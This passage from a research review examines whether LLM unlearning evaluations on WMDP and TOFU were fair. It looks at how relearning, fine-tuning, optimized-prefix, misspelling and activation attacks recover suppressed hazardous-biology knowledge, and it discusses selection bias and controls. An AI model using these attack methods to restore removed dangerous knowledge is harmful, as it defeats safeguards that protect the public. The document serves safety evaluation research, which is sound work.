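The unlearning methods had one main hyperparameter, the coefficient on the loss term that preserves performance on the retain set. Reducing it makes unlearning harsher. Deeb and Roger looked for a value that gave low forget accuracy while lowering retain accuracy by at most 5% of its original value. They list all their RTT settings but don't do the same for the unlearning methods, so it is unclear how many values they tried.

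Deeb and Roger did vary the text used for unlearning, and their results give the objection some support. Gradient difference worked best when unlearning, RTT and the final test all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer. The main results use plain sentences for every method, so they don't show gradient difference at its best setting in their own comparison. Deeb and Roger had good reasons for choosing plain sentences, which gave the best balance across methods and are a better test of whether the fact is gone.

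Che and colleagues used more kinds of attack and tuned each one less. They used nine fine-tuning configurations. Four update all the model's weights, four use LoRA on biology papers, and one uses LoRA on Wikipedia text. For each unlearned model, they report the score after the most successful of twelve tampering attacks, which are these nine and three that don't involve fine-tuning.

It is unclear how long the fine-tuning attacks were. According to the text, each used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and the abstract repeats the 16-step limit. But the table of settings lists four configurations with 400 examples and either 25 or 50 steps. (The 25-step entry is inconsistent, because two passes through 400 examples in batches of 16 take 50 steps.) The other five configurations use 64 examples and between 1 and 16 steps. Some of the best-attack scores may therefore come from longer attacks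 than the text describes.

For the defenses, Che and colleagues started from each method's published implementation and adjusted it to make gradual progress across eight checkpoints and reach a high unlearning score at the end. A developer would care only about the final score. Che and colleagues list one final setting per method and don't say how many they tried. Choosing among the eight checkpoints is a small search over training length, but all eight share the same learning rate and loss weights.

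Following the original implementations, they trained gradient difference, ELM and representation rerouting with LoRA, and the other five methods without it. The three LoRA methods had the highest accuracies after tampering, so LoRA could explain part of their failure. This is only weak evidence, because the methods also differ in their objectives and rerouting's accuracy is just 0.01 above RepNoise's. Still, a developer tuning a method to keep accuracy low after an attack would have tried training it both with and without LoRA.

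Łucki and colleagues tuned their attack much less. They used a single fine-tuning recipe, with one learning rate and three epochs, and never searched for a better one. They ran it on three datasets at six sample sizes, from 5 to 1,000 examples.

Later studies also differ widely in how much they tune their attacks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applies one attack setting to every model: 50 forget-set documents, five epochs, and a learning rate at the conservative end of the usual range. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tries two amounts of forget-set data at three learning rates and reports the highest score on the rest of the forget set. It also runs a second attack with 1,000 unrelated instructions at three learning rates, and averages three repetitions of each attack.

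The table compares the three main studies.

| | Attack settings per unlearned model | Defense settings | How the researchers chose the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | 6 learning rates × 6 epochs, on 2 choices of V | One strength coefficient; number of values not stated | Low forget accuracy, with at most 5% of retain accuracy lost |
| Che and colleagues | 9 fine-tuning configurations, 3 other tampering attacks, 5 prompt attacks | One final setting and 8 checkpoints per method; number tried not stated | Unlearning score before any attack |
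| Łucki and colleagues | 1 fine-tuning recipe on 3 datasets at 6 sample sizes, plus attacks on prompts and activations | RMU as released; a "limited" search for NPO and DPO | Balance of forgetting and usefulness |

The objection is right that the first two studies document a broader search for attacks than for defenses. The exact ratio is unknown because none of the three studies reports how many defense settings were discarded.

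### How much the best of 36 results can mislead

Reporting the best of many results raises the reported score even if every setting is equally good. If a single result is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, then the best of $n$ independent results is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. This probability shrinks as $n$ grows, so the expected best result rises.

*Show Your Work* (2019) recommends that researchers publish the expected best result for every tuning budget up to the one they used. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) warns that researchers who leave this out may conclude that a smaller model beats a bigger one when the budget is small, and the opposite when it is larger. Rankings of unlearning methods could also change with the tuning budget.

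For RTT, the worst case is an unlearned model that knows nothing about V and guesses. Its expected accuracy is 25%. Two choices of V contain 314 questions in total, so the standard error of one result is about 2.4 percentage points. The best of 36 independent results lies on average about 2.12 standard errors above the mean:

$$0.25 + 2.12 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{314}} \approx 0.30$$

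A model with no knowledge would therefore appear to score about 30%, or about 31% if Deeb and Roger picked the best epoch separately for each choice of V, as their description suggests. The actual inflation should be smaller because the 36 results are not independent. Successive epochs of one run produce similar models, and every setting is tested on the same questions.

Deeb and Roger measured this case when they ran RTT on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, to check that training on some birthdays doesn't help with others. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%, about six points above chance. Selection alone could produce roughly that result, although T may also have helped a little.

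Six points can't account for a recovery rate of 88%. An ignorant model scoring 31.2% would reach that rate only if the original model scored about 35% or less after RTT, but Deeb and Roger looked for facts that models knew well before unlearning. If the original model scored 70%, the ignorant model's recovery rate would be 45%.

Selecting the best result also inflates both scores used to calculate the recovery rate, so most of the inflation cancels out. Suppose RTT really brings the unlearned model to 56% and the original model to 64.5%, a recovery rate of 87%. Taking the best of 36 independent results would raise the two scores to about 62% and 70%, but the recovery rate only to 88%.

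The same calculation gives an even smaller effect for Che and colleagues. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. If they used nearly all of them, a model that only guesses would score about 27% on average after the best of 12 tampering attacks. Every fluent model in their benchmark scored at least 57%.

Selection bias matters more when comparing methods with similar scores. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of a single score at up to 5.5 points in either direction, so their data can't distinguish a method that lets attacks recover 88% of the accuracy from one that lets them recover 93%. Selection bias also matters more when a method seems to have worked, because an accuracy of 30% after an attack could mean that the model has a little knowledge left or none.

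*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) later reduced the problem. It uses RTT but averages accuracy over windows of 10 epochs for WMDP and 3 for historical years before taking the maximum, so a single epoch with high accuracy by chance affects the result less. It would be cleaner to choose the learning rate and epoch on one group of questions and report accuracy on another.

### Recovery without a long search

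A large attack budget could also be a problem when recovery isn't due to luck, if the attack works only at a few carefully chosen settings. The knowledge would still be there, but slightly more tuning might have been enough for the defense to hold. Several results suggest that recovery is much easier than that.

The simplest case is one of Che and colleagues' nine configurations, a single gradient step on 64 passages from WMDP's biology retain set, which contains no hazardous material. That step raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The disagreement over 16 or 50 steps doesn't affect this result, and choosing the best of nine configurations could add only a point or two to the gain by luck.

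Łucki and colleagues provide similar evidence. They used one untuned fine-tuning recipe with five samples and restored nearly all of the RMU model's lost accuracy. A more thorough search could only have increased recovery, so the complaint that researchers tuned the attack harder than the defense is weak for their fine-tuning results.

The defenses may also have been too gentle because the researchers required the model to stay useful. Deeb and Roger tested this by lowering RMU's retain coefficient from 1,000 to 0 on the questions about historical years. Forget accuracy fell before retain accuracy did. At the harshest settings, retain accuracy also fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Yet after RTT, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high.

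This is strong evidence against one version of the objection. RMU would not have removed the facts even if a developer had made it harsh enough to leave the model useless, so the 5% limit on damage does not explain why RMU failed to remove them. When Deeb and Roger also allowed the other methods to do unlimited damage, RTT could often, but not always, recover the facts.

But the test mostly varies how strongly each method is applied, and applying RMU more strongly only scrambles the activations more. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with different layers, a different learning rate, or a different kind of forget-set text. High recovery across the whole range of one coefficient makes it less likely that another setting would have worked, but doesn't rule it out.

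In one experiment, Deeb and Roger spent more effort on the defense than on the attack. They wanted to test whether RTT could recover individual facts hidden in a model, so they trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, with other invented birthdays as the retain set. Because the layers that had learned the facts stayed the same, the facts had to still be in the weights.

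Getting this to work took an extensive search over settings, and even the best setting needed several attempts. The resulting model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. RTT then brought the forgotten ones back to 83% quickly and without repeated attempts. The extra tuning had improved the hiding but did not stop the attack. The experiment can't show whether tuning can produce removal, because Deeb and Roger designed it so that removal was impossible. It does show that RTT can recover facts that a model hides one by one, at least in this artificial case.

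### Why security researchers tune the attack

Heavy tuning of attacks is normal in computer security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. To show that a defense works, researchers must show that no attack within its stated conditions can beat it. A failed attack is weak evidence of this, because attacks often fail due to mistakes the attacker could correct.

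Carlini and colleagues consider default settings insufficient even for the best known attacks, because those settings were chosen against older defenses and may work badly on a new one. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and will spend as long as necessary to beat it. They also recommend checking that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't increase success. If it does, the attack was stopped too early.

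The record of published defenses supports this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines 13 defenses, looking for reasons each might still be vulnerable and building an attack around those reasons. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat 12 defenses that protect language models against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They list unlearning methods among the many defenses that variants of simple, known attacks have defeated.

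Testing RMU only with an unadapted attack would have overstated its robustness. Researchers had reported that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding adversarial prompts, did not work against it. Łucki and colleagues suspected that the noise RMU adds to activations was confusing the attack. They changed the attack to compare the activations of the unlearned and original models in the layers RMU had altered, starting with the question, and to give more weight to early tokens. After optimizing on six questions, they raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

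Using an identical attack for every model, as *TRIAGE* does, has the same weakness, because a learning rate that suits one model may be far too low for another. RTT succeeded against RepNoise only after Deeb and Roger searched more learning rates and epochs than usual. In the discussion of *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a commenter asked how much of a new method's apparent robustness was due to too little relearning. The author agreed to publish relearning curves and to use a setup like Deeb and Roger's, in which the attack can run until it stops improving.

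The comparison with security does not extend to how attacks are scored, though. For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests running many attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, this rule would greatly overstate what a model knows, because a model that guessed independently at each of 36 settings would get almost every question right at least once. Researchers who measure knowledge have to score each attack over the whole set of questions, as Deeb and Roger do and as Che and colleagues do.

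Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to respect the conditions under which a defense is supposed to work. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU assumes that the attacker can only query the model. A successful fine-tuning attack therefore doesn't show that RMU fails under its own assumptions. Fine-tuning is still a fair way to test whether the knowledge is in the weights, and it is relevant for a developer who plans to publish them.

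The most important limit is that a successful attack does not prove the technique behind a defense has no merit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explicitly avoids drawing that conclusion about its thirteen defenses, because some versions of the techniques may well improve robustness. The same caution applies to unlearning. Security practice justifies tuning attacks as hard as possible, which answers the complaint that 36 attack settings are unfair. It does not justify tuning the defense lightly when the conclusion is about what unlearning can do.

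### The search missing from the defense side

Neither Deeb and Roger nor Che and colleagues chose their defenses by accuracy after the attack. Deeb and Roger came closer by measuring accuracy after RTT for a range of strengths and text formats, but they chose the strength for their main results by its effect on forget and retain accuracy before RTT. Che and colleagues attacked all 65 of their models, so they already had the data to choose among checkpoints by post-attack accuracy.

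Tuning for low accuracy before an attack can favor a different model than tuning for low accuracy after it. Suppose one setting lowers accuracy to 26% and an attack raises it to 65%, while another setting lowers accuracy only to 32% but the attack raises it only to 45%. If both damage general ability equally, a search on the unlearning score would always choose the first over the second, and searching longer wouldn't change that. The researchers would then report 65% accuracy after the attack, when a different target might have led them to the model with 45%. Nobody knows how often this happens, because finding such cases requires attacking the settings that researchers normally discard.

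The studies probably left this out partly because of the compute it would take. Deeb and Roger list RTT's compute demands as a limitation. Their attack takes 12 training runs for each unlearned model. Trying 36 defense settings as well, and attacking each one, would take 432 attack runs for one method on one set of facts, or 3,888 for their three methods and three sets of pretraining facts. A smaller search is feasible, and *RepSelect* (2026) gives every method it compares five trials tuned on a post-attack score.

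Such a search would also need safeguards. If a developer tries 36 equally good settings and reports the lowest post-attack accuracy, chance will make the defense look stronger by about as much as it makes an attack look stronger when the attacker reports the highest. With 314 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest of 36 independent results would be about 54%. The developer would therefore have to retest the selected model on new questions. A defense tuned against one attack may resist only that attack, so the attacker should also get to adapt whenever somebody changes the defense, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends.

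## Whether a tuned attack teaches the model the answers

Heavy tuning can also mislead because the harder an attacker optimizes, the more information can pass from the attacker's data into the model. A model that answers correctly after an attack may therefore have learned the answers from it. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to both fine-tuning attacks and optimized prompts. Whether the model already had the answers is central to the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge, but it may matter little to a company that publishes its weights because, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) points out, malicious actors can trivially put unlearned information back into such a model.

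### A quiz about people who don't exist

Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, allows a clean test because it was released before TOFU and can't know anything about the benchmark's 200 invented authors. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Anyone who ran the same attack on an unlearned model would have reported that the attack had recovered knowledge.

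Phi-1.5 may have improved by learning how to take this kind of quiz or by picking up hints in the wording of the options. It may also have learned relevant facts about the people in the quiz. Feng and colleagues treat the questions as if they were about distinct people, but the quiz has ten questions per author, so a random draw of 500 training questions would leave out only about 6% of the authors. If they split the quiz by question rather than by author, most held-out questions were about people who also appeared in the training data. Knowing where someone was born, for example, helps in guessing what language they write in.

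In each case the score rose even though there was no old knowledge to recover, so the warning holds for TOFU. The size of the effect may differ on other benchmarks.

### How much a prefix can hold

The optimized prompt attack used by Łucki and colleagues looks even more suspicious, because it searches an enormous number of strings for one prefix of about 100 tokens that works on any hazardous question. It brought the RMU model to 53.9% on WMDP biology, the NPO model to 46.0%, and the safety-trained DPO model to 49.0%.

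Feng and colleagues compare the information needed for such a score with the information a prefix can carry. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, and the test has just under 1,300 questions, so they estimate the need as

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

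They conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers.

The first figure is too high, which actually helps their argument. A guesser gets a quarter of the answers right for free, and a code that tolerates mistakes can be much shorter than one that spells out 55% of the answers. If the answers are random, the minimum for getting 55% of them right is

$$2 - H(0.45) - 0.45 \log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits per question},$$

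where $H$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. That comes to about 380 bits for the whole test, which would fit in 26 tokens. A 100-token prefix has room to spare.

Even when a prefix has room for the answers, the search can put them there only if it has access to them. Łucki and colleagues optimized on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Encoding all six answers in the prefix would raise the score by less than half a percentage point, whereas the RMU model's score rose by 24 points, or about 300 questions.

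Information about the other answers could have entered the prefixes in two ways, and neither seems large enough. The original model, which knows many of the answers, guided the search, but the search used only its responses to the six questions. The attackers could also have chosen among finished prefixes by their test scores. Łucki and colleagues analyze 24 prefixes for the RMU model, with a wide range of scores. Picking the best of 24 conveys at most 4.6 bits of information, and if all 24 were useless, luck would raise the best one's score by about two and a half points.

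The model would also have to decode the message. Feng and colleagues say that nobody can immediately rule this out, because transformers are universal sequence approximators. But the universal approximation theorem concerns what a transformer can compute with suitably chosen weights. An attacker who controls only the prefix can't change the weights, and nobody trained them to read such a code.

So the prefix is almost certainly not a list of answers, but it could still carry a rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal way to distinguish teaching a model something from revealing what it already knows. It takes the number of bits needed to encode the training labels one after another while the model learns, and subtracts the number needed to encode them with the finished model. The difference measures how much predictive structure training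 added to the weights. One of the paper's toy models shows how a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so six questions could be enough to find a rule that works on hundreds. That rule could be "stop reacting to the hazardous topic", which would work only if the knowledge were still in the weights. It could also be "pick the most detailed option", which would work even if the model knew no biology.

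### What guessing is worth on WMDP

The second rule works surprisingly well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. It also tested three large models on the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then measured how much these hints help a model that never learned the material. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter used a classifier to keep some of those documents in the last stage of training.

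| Pretraining data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

A model trained on almost no text about hazardous biology thus scores about 40% on the full test, rather than the 25% expected from chance. Some of the difference comes from hints in the options, and the rest from general biology or documents the filter missed. An unlearned model that scores 26% or 30% is below this baseline, so unlearning has suppressed its ability to guess as well as its knowledge. An attack could bring it back to 40% without recovering any dangerous knowledge. The baseline may be higher for Zephyr or Llama 3, which are stronger models and probably guess better.

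There is weak evidence that attacks restore a model's ability to guess from cues such as the length of the options. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) on which an attack raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

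These hints also make it harder to interpret the second experiment by Feng and colleagues, which they offer as direct support for their information estimate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it memorized the test, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimize a prefix. When they placed the prefix before questions to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge about the forget set.

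The experiment shows that a gain under an optimized prefix isn't necessarily the return of unlearned knowledge, because the ordinary model's score rose by 14 points even though it had never undergone unlearning. The overfitted model also held every answer, which made it a better source to copy from than the original model used in the attack by Łucki and colleagues.

But this search, too, used the guide's responses to only seven questions, whose answers amount to 14 bits. Almost none of the guide's memorized answers to the rest of the test could have entered the prefix. More likely, the prefix made the model better at guessing or drew out biology knowledge that it had but hadn't been using. A score of 39.9% is consistent with both explanations, and Che and colleagues' best prompt attack also raised the score of their intact 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.70 to 0.75. One could test for injection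 by optimizing a second prefix in the same way, with a guide that had not memorized the test, and checking whether the gain disappeared.

### Picking a letter and writing an answer

If a prefix mainly improves guessing, it should help only when the model can see the options. Feng and colleagues found something close to this. With the prefix attack, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out, little better than without the prefix. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy also depended on scoring. It returned to about the original level when the model chose a letter, but stayed below that level when they compared the average log-probability of each answer's text, particularly for NPO.

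Some of the gap between formats also appears in models that have not undergone unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and scored seven such models by the probability of each answer's text, the models did 16 to 26 points worse than on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, fell from 72.4% to 46.3%. A drop between formats therefore does not prove that an attack supplied the answers.

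RMU also disrupts long answers in particular, because once the model meets a hazardous term, the noise in its activations persists and the text soon becomes incoherent. Choosing a letter takes one token, so a partial repair may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Łucki and colleagues found that the prefixes with the highest accuracy did not always produce the most fluent text, and that some prefixes restored a fluent model whose answers were often wrong and overconfident. The 26.3% could mean that the prefix is a trick that works on multiple-choice tests, or that it restored access to the knowledge without repairing the model's ability to write. The two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

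Sometimes a format effect is evidence that the model still had the answers. One model that Łucki and colleagues trained with DPO scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with the usual chat markers around the question and 46.8% without them. Leaving out the markers can't teach the model biology, so the training had suppressed the answers mainly in the chat format it used.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report leakage in several formats. This is good advice for both sides of the dispute, because their own results differed by format. RMU and NPO both reduced the model's success when it only had to pick a letter. For written answers, they measured the shortest prompt that could make each model produce the right answer. Compared with the original model, RMU made hazardous answers harder to obtain, but NPO tended to make them easier to obtain.

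### Attacks that never see an answer

Łucki and colleagues ran two attacks that leave out the answers, which is the simplest way to avoid teaching them to the model. These attacks are better evidence than the prefix.

One attack altered the spelling of the test questions so that the RMU model would not recognize the hazardous topic. It chose where to make changes by how strongly each part of the question triggered RMU's noise, and did not use the answers. At one setting, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Misspelling a question can only make it harder to understand, so the ability that seemed to be missing must have been in the weights.

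The other was a version of their activation attack that doesn't need the original model. Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions to remove from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. Accuracy rose to as much as 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, depending on the harmless text. The attack can't have taught the model the answers, because no outside model supplied any. But a strong guesser can reach these scores from the options, so the attack may only have revived the model's ability to guess.

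### Independent facts and unrelated data

Fine-tuning needs other controls because it feeds data to the model. RTT tests the model on facts that the training data can't help with, and a model that didn't know the invented birthdays reached only 31.2% on them. But this control doesn't fully rule out learning from the training data on Deeb and Roger's WMDP questions. If longer options tend to be correct, training on T could teach the model to prefer them, which would raise accuracy on V even though the facts are independent. Their questions on historical years avoid this problem because every option is a year, so length doesn't help identify the answer. Accuracy on V returned close to its original level on those questions too.

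*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave an attacker part of the forget set and found that the attack recovered little beyond the supplied facts. If the test had included those facts, correct answers about them would have been miscounted as recovered knowledge.

Another control is to train on data unrelated to the forget set. Ten retain-set samples brought the RMU model to 61.6%, as noted earlier. (Feng and colleagues cite 62.4% after five retain-set samples, but that result came from five forget-set samples. The correct figure supports the same point.) Unrelated data doesn't always restore the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested relatives of RMU and found that a few samples from the forget set or on related topics restored the knowledge fully, but irrelevant samples did not. Fan and colleagues found a similar result for RMU in a 14-billion-parameter model. In such cases, either training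 on unrelated data was too weak to undo the unlearning or the related data taught the model something.

It is also hard to say which data count as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB recovered more after training on text with a similar sentence structure than after training on text about the same topic. If structure matters more than topic, data on a different topic aren't necessarily neutral. But sentence structure alone contains no facts, so this kind of recovery suggests that the training revealed knowledge the model still had rather than teaching it the answers.

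Unrelated data can also raise the score by partly repairing a model that unlearning damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gradient ascent had badly damaged a Zephyr model. Relearning then raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the gain is poor evidence about the targeted facts. Researchers therefore need to report general accuracy both before and after the attack.

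### The same attack on a model that never learned

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Only the amount by which the unlearned model then outscores it can count as recovered knowledge, and only if the two models are otherwise alike.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come close to this ideal, since they share their architecture and most of their training with the unfiltered one. They applied representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, to the unfiltered model and then fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia text. The rerouted model's protection quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Since the fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology, it revealed knowledge that the rerouted model already had.

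They then fine-tuned on the WMDP forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protection was added after pretraining. It therefore seems unlikely that a model could learn from scratch, from a handful of forget-set samples, what the filtered models learned so slowly from hundreds of millions of tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because Zephyr and Llama 3 saw far more text in pretraining and may learn new biology faster.

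Learning the quiz format also seems to matter little. O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had removed anything that matched their blocklist. Both models' accuracy on the harder-to-guess questions rose by about 2 points. These models had already seen millions of instruction-following examples, which may be why they gained less than Phi-1.5 did on TOFU.

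Two other results support Feng and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues optimized changes to the models' activations on 32 questions outside the test. This attack was surprisingly effective on the filtered models when they could see the answer options but failed when they couldn't, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They also trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false, which often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so these models had probably also become better at exploiting the test.

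*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used the same kind of control in a smaller experiment. It trained one model on all the data and an "oracle" on data without the forget set, then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When both were fine-tuned on the forget set, the copy relearned significantly faster than the oracle. This attack teaches both models, but the copy's faster relearning suggests that it had kept something from its original training. However, Rosati and colleagues' warning about reading too much into relearning speed applies here.

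### Which negative findings pass

Deeb and Roger's result on historical years is the least open to the objection that the attack taught the model the answers, because the facts are independent of each other and the answer options contain few clues. Their WMDP result is probably sound too, but also running RTT on a model that never learned the material would have made it stronger.

The recovery of RMU from ten retain-set samples also passes. RMU scored 61.6% after the attack, higher than any of the three large models scored from the options alone, and the samples come from outside the forget set. NPO's score of 52.7% after the same attack is less conclusive, but 1,000 retain-set samples restored it completely. Fan and colleagues' NPO model, which recovered after training on mathematics or sentiment, passes too. It scored 0.72 on MMLU before the attack, so it could still take a multiple-choice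 test.

After Che and colleagues trained for a single step on retain-set text, models from six of their eight unlearning methods scored above 45%, and most of those scored above 50%. These scores are higher than the filtered models' scores, but good guessing might explain them. Their strongest tampering attacks raised the fluent models' scores to between 57% and 71%. Guessing is unlikely to explain those results, except perhaps for RMU, which had the lowest score.

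The optimized prefix does not pass on its own. Its score of 53.9% is no higher than a large model can get without reading the questions, and the gain nearly vanished in written answers. Feng and colleagues are right to call this result inconclusive, though for these reasons rather than because of their bit count.

Relearning on the forget set, which Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, may also teach the model the answers, and researchers can't rule this out without running the same attack on a model that lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers can now run that comparison at 6.9 billion parameters without paying for pretraining.

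## Whether better settings make ordinary methods hold

Some attacks recovered answers that they could not have taught the model, so the attacked models must still have held the knowledge. But this could be because of the settings the researchers used rather than the methods. If so, a developer who searched for good settings properly should be able to use an ordinary method, such as NPO or gradient difference, to produce a useful model that withstands the same attacks.

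### How much settings matter before an attack

Settings strongly affect ordinary scores. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared RMU with KL minimization on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The score was average accuracy on the retain set minus that on the forget set, using examples held out from unlearning. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU scored clearly higher, and KL minimization seemed to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL minimization scored much higher than RMU. After a separate search for the best settings for each of nine methods, gradient difference, one of the simplest, ranked first on this model and second on another. NPO ranked last on both.

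Good settings for one model may also be poor for the next. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed up to seven training runs to find a good configuration, then about six more after changing the model or the dataset. The old settings were still a better starting point than none. This matters for any study with negative results that reused a method's published defaults on a new model, but not for attacks on the Zephyr model released by RMU's own developers.

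Part of the difficulty is that a developer can't tell from the training loss alone when to stop unlearning. Yang and colleagues found that the loss kept moving in one direction during unlearning, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

Even seven runs per method left a lot of room for improvement. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, the best of seven gradient difference models scored 5.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 5.57 for the original model without unlearning. Yang and colleagues then trained two gradient difference models and searched for the best weighted average of their weights and the original's. The averaged model scored 7.78, and finding it took about 70% less computing time than the seven runs.

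The objection is right that a lightly tuned method can look much worse than it is. But models that scored better before an attack did not reliably resist it better. When Yang and colleagues tested their averaged models with relearning, some resisted it better than the conventionally tuned models and others did worse.

### What developers tune for

The two most careful attempts to compare methods fairly also chose their settings without looking at accuracy after an attack.

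In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a shared code base for unlearning methods and benchmarks. They compared eight methods on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and report 27 tuning trials for each, though the grids they list contain between 20 and 27 combinations. For example, they tried three learning rates, three weights on the retain set and three values of $\beta$ for NPO. They kept the setting with the best harmonic mean of two scores, one for how little of the forget set the model still showed and one for how useful it remained. A harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a model that forgot everything and was no longer useful would score poorly.

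The final ranking depended heavily on whether it included a privacy score, which measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forget set. With the privacy score, SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, ranked first and gradient difference ranked last. Without it, gradient difference ranked first and SimNPO sixth. A claim that an attack broke "the best method" therefore depends on which scores are included, and researchers have not agreed on that.

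Dorna and colleagues recommend using relearning only in a final audit before release, because it requires extra training and access to the weights. That is reasonable for routine development, but it means the search never selects settings for their resistance to attack.

They did run relearning on a pool of about 400 unlearned models from the eight methods, to test which metrics can be trusted. They set aside models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or had not clearly forgotten the material. Then they fine-tuned the rest on the full forget set for one epoch and compared their gains with those of a control model trained without the forget set. On several metrics, a significant fraction of the unlearned models regained the material faster than the control.

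One bad configuration is unlikely to explain these results, since the pool covers many settings and excludes the ruined models. The results also partly support the objection, because other models in the pool recovered no faster than the control. A developer would want to examine those models, but Dorna and colleagues ran the experiment to evaluate metrics rather than to choose settings. The test also measures how quickly models relearn the forgotten facts themselves, so neither outcome establishes what the weights contained.

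Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, address a different problem. One method often forgets more while another retains more, and then it is unclear which is better. Their procedure, unlearning with control (UWC), makes retention roughly equal before comparing forgetting. It mixes the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$:

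$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

The mixed model is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha = 1$. For each method, UWC picks the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a chosen share of the original model's performance on the retain set. The method whose mixed model then shows the least knowledge of the forget set ranks first.

UWC measures what the model still shows by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly by itself. If the model must be given the first 3 words of a 10-word answer to produce the rest, the extraction strength is 0.7.

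Older methods did well when they were tuned and compared at equal retention. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was made to forget a tenth of TOFU, extraction strength fell from 0.83 to 0.10 with gradient difference, 0.28 with KL minimization, 0.37 with NPO and 0.75 with RMU. On the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO beat both gradient difference and KL minimization at the same task. Wang and colleagues conclude that many reported advances reflect methods that forgot too much or too little, and that properly tuned variants of gradient ascent can outperform newer methods.

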